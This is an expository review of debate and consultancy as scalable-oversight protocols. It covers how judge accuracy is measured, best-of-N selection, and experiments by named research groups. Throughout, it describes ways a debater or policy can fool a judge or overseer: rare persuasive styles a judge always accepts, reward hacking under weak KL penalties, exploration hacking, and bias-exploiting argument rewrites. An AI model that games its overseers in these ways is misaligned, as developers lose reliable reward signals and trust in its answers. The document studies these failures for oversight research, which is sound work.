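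Assigned consultancy seems reasonable for testing whether an opponent protects the judge from a model that argues for falsehoods. It is much less suitable for showing that debate improves on how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, but one where nobody has told the model which answer to defend. In a shorter version of their paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues write that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight protocol than with open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer, from a frontier model.

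### Scoring the agent instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on how often the consultant is right. Their agent score difference compares how well an agent does by arguing for the true answer with how well it does by arguing for the false one:

$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the judge's probability for the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the judge's probability for the false answer after the agent has argued for it. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge's belief determines the agent's reward, a positive difference $p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}}$ means that the agent earns a higher reward by arguing for the true answer.

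In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two runs produce the same transcript, so $p_{\text{false}} = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$ and the measure is just another way of scoring the judge. In consultancy, the measure can give a completely different result from accuracy.

If an agent argues for the true answer 90% of the time and the judge always believes it with certainty, accuracy is 90%. But the judge assigns probability 1 to whichever answer the agent argues for, true or false, so the difference is $\log 1 - \log 1 = 0$ and the agent would lose nothing by lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this protocol OpenTrust and regard it as equivalent to having no oversight. The 90% figure is realistic, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems.

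Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when a consultant argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when a consultant argues for that. Both numbers are above 0.5, so the judge always sides with the consultant. If the consultant argues for the false answer half the time, accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Yet the agent score difference is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$, so the consultant still scores higher by arguing for the true answer.

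Counting verdicts discards the information in this judge's probabilities. Averaging the probabilities over the two consultants would recover it. The judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing one consultant and 0.4 after hearing the other. The average is 0.6, so the combined verdict is correct every time. The same judge reading the same transcripts therefore scores 50% if the experimenter counts the two verdicts separately and 100% if the experimenter averages the probabilities first.

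The agent score difference also depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic rule, it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a judge who gave 0.8 and 0.6 and a judge who gave 0.4 and 0.3 would both produce a difference of 0.29. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used squared errors in their experiment because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Their formula then simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$, which gives 0.4 for the first judge and 0.2 for the second.

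The experiment used 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, without a calculator. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. On the squared-error scale, scores can range from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
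| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate does much better than consultancy but only slightly better than the judge alone. For debate and the judge alone, the score can be converted into the judge's average belief in the true answer. Over 100 questions, that average was about 0.81 without help and between 0.84 and 0.86 after a debate.

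Consultancy also did much worse than a single argument that the judge couldn't question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. This may be right, but the prompts also differed. The consultant was told that its arguments didn't have to be correct, while the agent making the single argument got the debaters' prompt and so was told to expect an opponent.

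Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as a small demonstration. Its models were instructed to act honestly or dishonestly, and their behavior may be a poor guide to that of a model that has learned to deceive. A positive average can include questions on which lying scores higher than honesty. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst scores as well as the average.

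### What a single percentage hides

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, 70 correct and 30 wrong, and two judges decide which to accept.

| Judge A | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 10 |

| Judge B | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 16 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 26 |

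Both judges are right 80% of the time, but Judge A accepts 20 of the 30 wrong answers (a false positive rate of 67%), while Judge B accepts 4 (13%). If every accepted answer earned a reward in training, 22% of Judge A's rewards and 7% of Judge B's would go to wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives are the more harmful mistake in training. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward.

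They report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, partly because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer. To calculate macro-F1, let $TP$ be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, $TN$ the wrong answers the judge rejects, $FP$ the wrong answers the judge accepts and $FN$ the correct answers the judge rejects. Each kind of answer gets its own F1 score:

$$F_1^{\text{correct}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} \qquad F_1^{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2TN}{2TN + FP + FN}$$

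Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. Judge A gets 0.88 for correct answers and 0.50 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.69. Judge B gets 0.84 and 0.72, for a macro-F1 of 0.78. A judge who accepted every answer would be 70% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

Some training experiments use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct and $q$ the share that the judge accepts. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

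$$\text{MCC} = \frac{(a-b)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 when every verdict is wrong. For a judge who accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers conventionally count as 0. Judge A scores 0.51 and Judge B scores 0.59.

Accuracy, macro-F1 and MCC do not treat false positives as worse than false negatives. Suppose that 50 answers are correct and 50 are wrong. One judge's only mistakes are accepting 20 wrong answers, and another's are rejecting 20 correct ones. Both judges have an accuracy of 80%, a macro-F1 of 0.79 and an MCC of 0.65, but the false positive rate is 40% for the first and zero for the second. Measuring how often a judge would reward wrong answers therefore requires the false positive rate itself.

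The choice of measure can also change whether a result is statistically significant. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant to the smaller Qwen pairing, macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.003), but accuracy by only 2.4 (p = 0.087).

### What the judge already knew

Human judges bring their own knowledge, so a person and a model can do well together even if the protocol contributes little. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than unaided people or the model alone. This seemed to show that even simple conversation helps people oversee a model.

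Recchia and colleagues found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge across many subjects, people who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people didn't talk to the model. They suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

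A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose the model is right on 75% of questions and the person knows the answer to a random 20% of all questions. Their combined accuracy is $20\% + 80\% \times 75\% = 80\%$, five points better than the model alone. If the model improves to 98%, the same strategy adds only 0.4 points.

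The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since they may instead have talked longer about harder questions. But the pattern didn't appear on QuALITY, where participants couldn't have known the answers beforehand, which makes the explanation more plausible. It also means the strategy can't explain why people with a model did well on QuALITY.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would be less useful. They asked 192 people about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% afterwards. Their final score was 16 points higher than their first, but four points lower than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answers.

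Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong. However, people who hadn't read the arguments had a better Brier score (0.329 against 0.376). Recchia and colleagues think this is because that group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

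Their second experiment gave people more time to check. In it, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They knew that most, but not all, of the answers were correct. The half who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest that they often took a failure to find contradicting evidence as a sign that the model was right. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Experts also thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong would help a non-expert find the correct answer.

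Neither experiment included a debate with several rounds, so debate might still help people who begin by trusting the model. An experiment with assigned consultancy would test this poorly, because a judge who knows that the consultant is wrong half the time has little reason to trust it. These participants were using a model that was right three times out of four, so they had good reason to trust it.

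## What follows from an accuracy figure, and for which debaters?

Accuracy, macro-F1 and the agent score difference are averages over transcripts from a particular set of models, prompts and questions. If the debaters start arguing differently, the same judge can get a different score.

### An average over particular debaters

Let $Q$ be the distribution of questions, $\pi$ the debaters together with their prompts, and $J$ the judge. Static judge accuracy estimates

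$$A(J,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\ \tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{J(\tau) = c(q)\}\big]$$

An accuracy figure estimates the probability that the judge picks the correct answer $c(q)$ when researchers draw a question $q$ and the debaters produce a transcript $\tau$ about it. Adding transcripts makes the estimate more precise, but only for those debaters and that kind of question.

It helps to sort the transcripts by the strategy the debaters use. If strategy $s$ appears in a share $\pi(s)$ of transcripts and the judge is right about a fraction $a_s$ of these, then

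$$A(J,\pi) = \sum_s \pi(s)\, a_s$$

When developers train debaters against a frozen judge, each $a_s$ stays the same. The shares $\pi(s)$ change, because training makes winning strategies more common, so the sum changes too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a gain of 4 percentage points in judge accuracy, but a test on the original debaters can't show whether accuracy will rise or fall.

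Style alone can noticeably change judges' verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one of 68 debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the effects of the individual techniques could be due to chance.

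Both sides got the rewritten arguments equally often, so the effect on average accuracy roughly cancels out. But Liu and colleagues' fitted statistical model implies that judges would be about 17 points more accurate when the truthful debater uses these techniques than when the other debater does. They also kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the arguments were mildly selected for persuasiveness.

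The choice of question also matters. After a debate, Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards. The researchers say the benefit carried over to related claims, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies the same reasoning to human judges. In theoretical versions of debate, people often answer only the small questions that a long argument comes down to. Suppose they get 2% of such questions wrong, measured on the questions people normally receive. That rate may not hold in debates, because trained debaters could steer nearly every dispute to the questions people get wrong. Developers can run the trained debaters to see which questions they lead judges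 to, but need the correct answers to measure how often people get those questions wrong.

UK AISI suggests letting the opponent overrule the human answer on a small share of questions, so that an argument wins only if it still holds when a few answers are wrong. Someone still has to decide which distribution of questions that share is measured over.

### Three claims that a good score might support

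A high static accuracy might lead someone to make any of these claims:

- The protocol helps this judge decide between these debaters.
- The judge's verdicts would make good rewards at the start of training.
- Training on the verdicts would produce a model that answers correctly and honestly.

Static accuracy is direct evidence that the protocol helps the judge, as long as the baseline is fair and the test is large enough. For some purposes, little more is needed. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish between using oversight to train a model and using it to catch a model's false statements. A developer who only wants to check a finished model's answers can run the test with that model as the debater, on questions like those it will face, so the debaters are the same in the test and in use.

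Using the verdicts as rewards is more demanding, because the judge has to assess answers that the policy itself would give. Most of the wrong answers in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment were picked at random. A judge could be good at rejecting those and still accept the model's own mistakes, which are likely to be more plausible. Elasky and colleagues come closer to training conditions because their proposer writes its own solutions. They think training needs a more accurate signal from the judge to succeed.

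A judge can be accurate even on the policy's own answers and still provide no useful training signal. Many training algorithms sample several answers to one question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones. A judge who accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one is 90% accurate. But all answers to the same question get the same reward, so none scores above the average and the correct ones are not reinforced. A better test would be whether the judge scores correct answers above wrong ones to the same question.

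The claim about the trained model goes furthest beyond the evidence. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, one of the researchers behind the human debate experiments said that supervisors had become more accurate, but that the goal was to train models to be more accurate.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show to argue that an AI is safe, using the example of one that does research inside an AI company. Training must have brought the debaters close to equilibrium, and debaters at equilibrium must rarely make mistakes. The error rate must also stay low while the AI is in use, and occasional errors must not be able to cause unacceptable harm.

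Judge accuracy is mainly evidence about how often debaters at equilibrium are wrong. But the safety argument by Buhl and colleagues requires judgments that are reliable "over the relevant distribution" of questions, and existing static tests use debaters that are probably far from equilibrium. Judge accuracy also can't rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain arguments so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

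### How an accurate judge can reward only wrong answers

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which makes it 90% accurate, except that it always accepts wrong answers written in a certain rare style, whatever a critic argues. If 1 answer in 10,000 uses this style, accuracy falls only to 89.99%.

If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, a policy that always answers correctly earns 0.9 on average, while one that always uses the rare style earns 1.0. The second policy's answers are all wrong and the judge accepts all of them, so proposer accuracy and judge accuracy are both zero.

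How far training moves towards the rare style depends partly on how strongly it favours high rewards. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a policy moves away from its starting behaviour. With the usual penalty, which uses a measure of difference called the KL divergence, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(s)\, e^{r_s/\beta}$$

where $r_s$ is the average reward for strategy $s$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this formula to a policy that starts out giving 70% right answers and can use the rare style on any question.

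| Penalty $\beta$ | Right answers | Answers in the rare style | Average reward | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 0.01% | 0.66 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 2% | 0.90 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 76% | 0.98 | 22% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

Training with this judge teaches the policy to answer almost everything correctly if the penalty is strong, but leaves the policy far worse than it began if the penalty is a tenth as strong. The judge's accuracy on the static test is 90% in both cases, because researchers run the test before training. Without an answer key, a developer would see only the average reward, which never goes down.

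*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this kind of failure in general terms. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, but optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

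In the example, the judge's verdicts are the proxy and correctness is the true reward. Their correlation before training is 0.77. The last two rows count as reward hacking because fewer than 70% of the answers are right. The row with $\beta = 0.02$ does not count as reward hacking, although the rare style has become about 200 times as common.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty for leaving the base policy, optimizing the proxy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a rare behaviour becomes common. Raising the rare style from 0.01% to 76% of answers adds about 7 to the KL divergence and about 5,800 to the chi-squared divergence.

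A guarantee of this kind is most useful for policies that stay close to their starting point. Irving and colleagues' theorem is about debaters that play optimally, which may behave very differently from the original model. Most real training would probably produce debaters between these two cases, where neither result is very reassuring.

Something like the example has happened in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model against a frozen judge. Without a critic, nearly all of the model's answers came to use one style of persuasion, while their accuracy fell. Debate with a word limit for the critic did much better. Google DeepMind notes in a post about the work that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

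### What a test of 300 transcripts can miss

Researchers might hope to find the rare style by reading the transcripts before training. In a test of ordinary size, it probably wouldn't be there. If a strategy appears in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts, the probability that a sample of 300 contains no examples is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{300} \approx 0.97$$

A million training samples would contain about 100 examples of the strategy even if it never became more common. It would become more common, because each success makes the policy more likely to use it again.

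If a debater uses a strategy in about 1 in 10,000 transcripts, researchers would need about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A judge with 90% accuracy would make about 3,000 mistakes on these, and one more would not stand out. If a strategy is missing from a test of 300 transcripts, researchers can be 95% confident only that it appears in less than about 1% of transcripts. A strategy just below that limit would appear nearly 10,000 times in a million transcripts.

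*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a similar problem with models in public use. Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A test can miss a failure because users send different kinds of queries, or simply because they send many more.

Jones and colleagues developed a method to handle the difference in scale. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave, even if it didn't do so in the test. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

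Debate researchers could perhaps estimate how likely each question is to produce an argument that fools the judge. This would help with the small sample, but it relies on the model and the kind of query staying the same, and training changes the model.

### Experiments that try to anticipate training

Inference-only experiments use models without updating their weights. Researchers who have also trained debaters sort these experiments into three kinds by what they can show about training.

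The simplest approach is to run debates and compute statistics, such as how often the verdicts are correct or how closely the proposer's reward tracks its accuracy. These statistics describe the policy at the start of training and suggest which way training will first push it. The results from Carro et al. and Elasky et al. are of this kind, as are most published figures for static judge accuracy.

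Researchers can also sample many debates on the same question and give more weight to the arguments that win. Best-of-N does this by keeping the argument the judge scores highest, and the formula behind the table above does it more gradually. These methods imitate stronger optimization, but they can select only from what the model already produces. Training can reach a strategy the original model would almost never use, through small changes that each win slightly more often.

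Arcadia Alignment, a research group that tests debate protocols with best-of-N, regards success in such tests as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. One reason is that best-of-N selects answers separately for each question, so it can't show a policy learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others.

The remaining approach is to simulate learning, for example by showing a model the results of earlier debates or rewriting its prompt until it wins more often. The researchers who proposed this classification tried letting debaters learn from examples in the prompt, and the debaters openly reasoned about how to persuade the judge. But their behavior seemed different from what training would produce, so the researchers prioritized actual training.

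Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a simpler way to allow for incentives. They let the agent's choice of answer depend on how much better it scores by telling the truth. If $D$ is the agent score difference, the agent argues for the true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{D/\beta}}{1 + e^{D/\beta}}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means that the agent responds more strongly to the reward. If $D$ is 0.29, the agent chooses the truth 57% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. This captures how incentives affect which answer the agent defends. It leaves out any change in how the agent argues, so it would miss the rare style in the example.

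### Why test fixed transcripts at all?

A poor result on fixed transcripts is a useful warning, because if a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones when training starts, the rewards will at first contain little except noise and the judge's own biases.

Static tests are also a cheap way to find faults in a protocol. The researchers behind the three-way classification used them to improve their prompts before training. They estimated that one small training run costs about $250, so comparing four set-ups with three runs each could cost $3,000. A larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much. A developer with many possible protocols could use static tests to choose a few for training.

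Testing a series of increasingly persuasive debaters gives better evidence than a single score, because it shows whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls as persuasiveness increases. *Empirical Progress on Debate* cites the upward trend that Khan and colleagues found as a reason to expect good results from further optimization. But that trend mostly reflected differences between models, and training a single model may have a different effect.

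Static tests can also make a protocol look worse than it is. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals, which barely affected their judges' verdicts, might still help in training, for instance by giving the policy a wider range of arguments to learn from. A critic too weak to help the judge at first might also improve with training.

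## What happens when debaters select their most convincing arguments?

Best-of-N keeps whichever of several answers the judge scores highest, which puts optimization pressure on the judge without training anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a larger N raises the chance of finding a strong answer but may also make it easier to find one that exploits the judge's errors.

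### What selection does to accuracy

Suppose a model has written a pool of $N$ answers. Rank them by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to $N$ for the highest. Now draw $n$ answers from the pool at random, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the highest rank. The probability of keeping the answer ranked $r$ is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above $r$, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below $r$. Once the judge has scored the pool, researchers can calculate the effect of any $n$ without generating more text.

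In a pool of ten answers where the only wrong one has the highest score, a single random draw is right 90% of the time. If the highest-scoring of $n$ draws with replacement is chosen, it is right only when every draw misses the wrong answer, so accuracy is $0.9^n$. That is 81% with two draws, 59% with five and about 35% with ten.

A judge who accepts all ten of these answers has a static accuracy of 90%. If a critic got the judge to reject the wrong answer and score it lowest, static accuracy would rise by ten points, while proposer accuracy with ten draws would rise by 65 points, from 35% to almost 100%. Under selection, a judge's mistakes matter far more when they are at the top of the ranking.

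Accuracy can also rise before it falls. Suppose five of the ten answers are right, and the judge ranks them above four of the wrong answers but below the fifth. Accuracy is then $0.9^n - 0.4^n$:

| Draws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer accuracy | 50% | 65% | 67% | 58% | 35% | 12% |

The first few draws mostly remove wrong answers that the judge recognizes as wrong, but further draws increasingly favour the one it misses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this pattern of improvement followed by decline as common in best-of-N sampling. An experimenter who stopped at three draws would see only the improvement.

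### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment extended the calculation to debate in 2026. For each question, the debating model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These more than 52,000 pieces of text per question cost about $500 when the debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The researchers had it answer yes or no to whether the solution was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

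They could then decide separately how hard each side optimizes:

1. For each solution, assume that the critic draws $m$ critiques and uses the one that lowers the judge's score the most. Calculate the solution's expected score.
2. Rank the solutions by these expected scores.
3. Apply the formula above with $n$ draws for the proposer.
4. Add up the probabilities of the correct solutions to get proposer accuracy.

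When $m$ is 1, the critic still attacks the solution but doesn't select its attacks. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had also used best-of-N in 2024, but on multiple-choice questions, and they measured the judge's accuracy, not the proposer's.

The main experiment used 28 questions: competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually failed but sometimes solved, so that selection could help. They told the critic to argue that the solution was wrong and never to concede, even if the solution looked right.

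Selecting solutions without a critic had opposite effects on different tasks. On the programming problems, the judge approved more of the selected solutions as the number of draws rose, but fewer were correct. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Both tasks used the same judge, so its usefulness as a source of reward depended heavily on the task.

Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and Lean tasks, where the judge approved fewer solutions and more of the selected ones were correct. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

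A debate also contains much more text than a solution alone, which could explain some of the benefit. To test this, the proposer was given extra room to think, equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs. The general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 more questions chosen at random from those Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right.

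Optimizing the critic barely changed proposer accuracy, which was about the same whether the critic used the most damaging of ten critiques or an unselected one. Arcadia Alignment reports this as a null result and doesn't conclude that stronger critics are useless. The estimates get noisier as $m$ grows because they depend on fewer critiques, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. On some tasks, the proposer was also already close to the maximum accuracy.

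The average combines problems with different results. On five of the ten programming problems, optimizing the critic raised accuracy, because the most damaging critiques were more likely to contain an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no such input, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples of a successful critique is less reassuring than it appears. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a star-shaped graph. The proposer's program used a guessed formula that fitted the sample case. Two critiques tested the formula on a star with two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The weaker critique's own calculation also gave 6, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell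 to zero.

The correct answer is 5, so the program is wrong on this case, but both critiques contain arithmetic errors. The stronger one won because its error happened to contradict the program. Selecting for damaging critiques would favour the same kind of error when the program is correct.

The unselected critic is also a stronger baseline than it may seem, because each solution's score in that condition is an average over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis, posted in the comments on the results, separated the benefit of averaging from the benefit of picking the most damaging critique. It found that averaging had a large effect and picking had a minimal one, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

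An earlier experiment by NYU's Alignment Research Group raised a similar doubt about what the adversarial part of debate contributes. The group varied its debaters' skill, partly through best-of-N, and the judge became more accurate as skill increased. But accuracy also increased with skill in baselines without debate's distinctive features.

### Varying how hard an agent optimizes

A 2026 experiment with images tested selection with players that search exhaustively, so neither side loses by overlooking a good move. It updates the game in which Irving and colleagues had two programs reveal pixels to a classifier. Each image has 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, sees only four. In consultancy, the consultant names the image's class, such as the digit 7, and picks all four cells. In debate, the proposer names the class and picks two cells, and an adversary picks the other two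 to lower the judge's score for that class.

To vary the players' strength, the researchers used quantilizers, which rank the options and pick one at random from the top $k$. With $k = 1$, a quantilizer always picks the best option, and with the largest possible $k$, it picks at random from all of them. For a consultant choosing four cells from 36, the largest $k$ is 58,905, the number of possible combinations.

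Only the choice of cells was random. The agent always named the class with the highest expected score, given the cells it might reveal, so the weakest agent named the class that the judge favoured on average over all possible sets of cells.

The first tests used a frozen judge trained on randomly chosen cells. The table shows how often the agent named the right class. The adjusted versions used images changed so that simple statistics could not distinguish the classes.

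| Images | Weakest agents | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, adjusted | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothes | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothes, adjusted | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photos | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photos, adjusted | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Proposer accuracy in consultancy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points as the consultant grew stronger. In debate it changed little, ending between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than with the weakest agents.

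Debate prevented most of the damage from optimization but produced little improvement. Even at the best strength for each set of images, equally strong debaters never beat the weakest agents by more than 2.9 points. The researchers' explanation is that the adversary mainly stops the proposer from relying on unusual sets of cells that fool the judge. Averaging the judge's opinion over random cells does this almost as well, much as averaging over critiques did in Arcadia Alignment's follow-up. Averaging works here because a random part of a picture usually gives some information about what the picture shows, whereas random lines from a book would rarely contain the answer to a particular question about it.

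#### When the two measures disagree

Judge accuracy alone would have given a misleading picture of consultancy. On the adjusted images of clothes, the judge was right 55.6% of the time with random cells. This rose to 63.2% as the consultant grew stronger, because it chose more informative cells. It then fell to 50.6% when the consultant was strong enough to exploit the judge. The consultant's own accuracy fell throughout, apart from tiny fluctuations, so for much of the range its answers were getting worse while the judge was becoming more accurate. Judge accuracy rose before falling on five of the six sets of images.

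The two measures also moved in opposite directions when only the adversary became stronger. The proposer's answers became slightly more accurate in almost every case, but the judge became less accurate.

Suppose an image shows a 7. Against a weak adversary, the proposer's expected score is 0.80 if it answers 7 and 0.85 if it answers 1, so it answers 1. A strong adversary can reveal part of the bar across the top, which lowers the score for 1 to 0.20. It can lower the score for 7 only to 0.45, so the proposer does better by giving the correct answer.

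On most images, however, the proposer would have named the right class anyway. The adversary still picks cells that lower the score for that class, so a stronger adversary makes the image harder to recognize. The frozen judge didn't know which class the proposer had named, so it had to identify the image from these cells alone. A stronger proposer helps the judge, because the class it tries to make recognizable is usually the right one.

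Irving and colleagues proposed that users take the trained model's answer without a debate. For those users, only the proposer's accuracy matters, so a fall in judge accuracy could be harmless.

#### Training the judge as well

The researchers then trained judges on the cells each protocol produced. Every protocol had the same search budget, and in the most realistic version the judge also knew which class the proposer had named.

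Debate no longer had a clear advantage. The best version of debate reached 94.1% proposer accuracy on digits, compared with 94.4% for consultancy, and 76.2% on the adjusted images of clothes, compared with 75.5%. On these two sets, debates were about 4 to 10 points less accurate when the players alternated single cells than when each player revealed two cells at once. The researchers had no clear explanation for this difference.

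These judges had learned mostly to believe the proposer, while giving lower scores to claims that the cells contradicted. Their accuracy was almost the same as the proposer's. Hiding which player had revealed which cell made little difference, so the judges were making little use of the fact that one player was an opponent.

This suggests that debate did well with the frozen judge mainly because that judge was unprepared for cells that someone had chosen. Judges in experiments with language models are usually frozen too, so the same explanation could apply to them. But language models can give a judge reasoning that it couldn't have produced itself, while the players in this game could only reveal parts of a picture. The researchers think that debate may help more when the judge is limited by its reasoning rather than by what it can see.

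### Does selection predict training?

Researchers disagree about how closely best-of-N selection resembles reinforcement learning, and so about how much its results show about debate as a training method. In an online discussion of the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, one reader was surprised that the "more persuasive" debaters had not learned from the judge through training, and thought this made the result much less general. Another replied that best-of-N is a very good approximation of reinforcement learning. A third thought the approximation was reasonable for moderate amounts of training, but expected actual training to apply far more optimization pressure.

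The best direct comparison of best-of-N and reinforcement learning comes from outside debate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of one large reward model (a model that predicts people's ratings) as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then used each method to optimize answers against the small models. As the small model's score increased, the true score rose and then fell along a similar curve for both methods. Reinforcement learning gave a lower true score at first but reached a higher peak.

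For this reason, Arcadia Alignment expects the direction of its curves to carry over to training better than their accuracy levels. If accuracy falls as the judge approves more solutions, it should fall in training too, and probably further. It adds that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) offers theoretical support, citing work showing that best-of-N becomes equivalent, in a limiting case, to reinforcement learning with a constraint on KL divergence.

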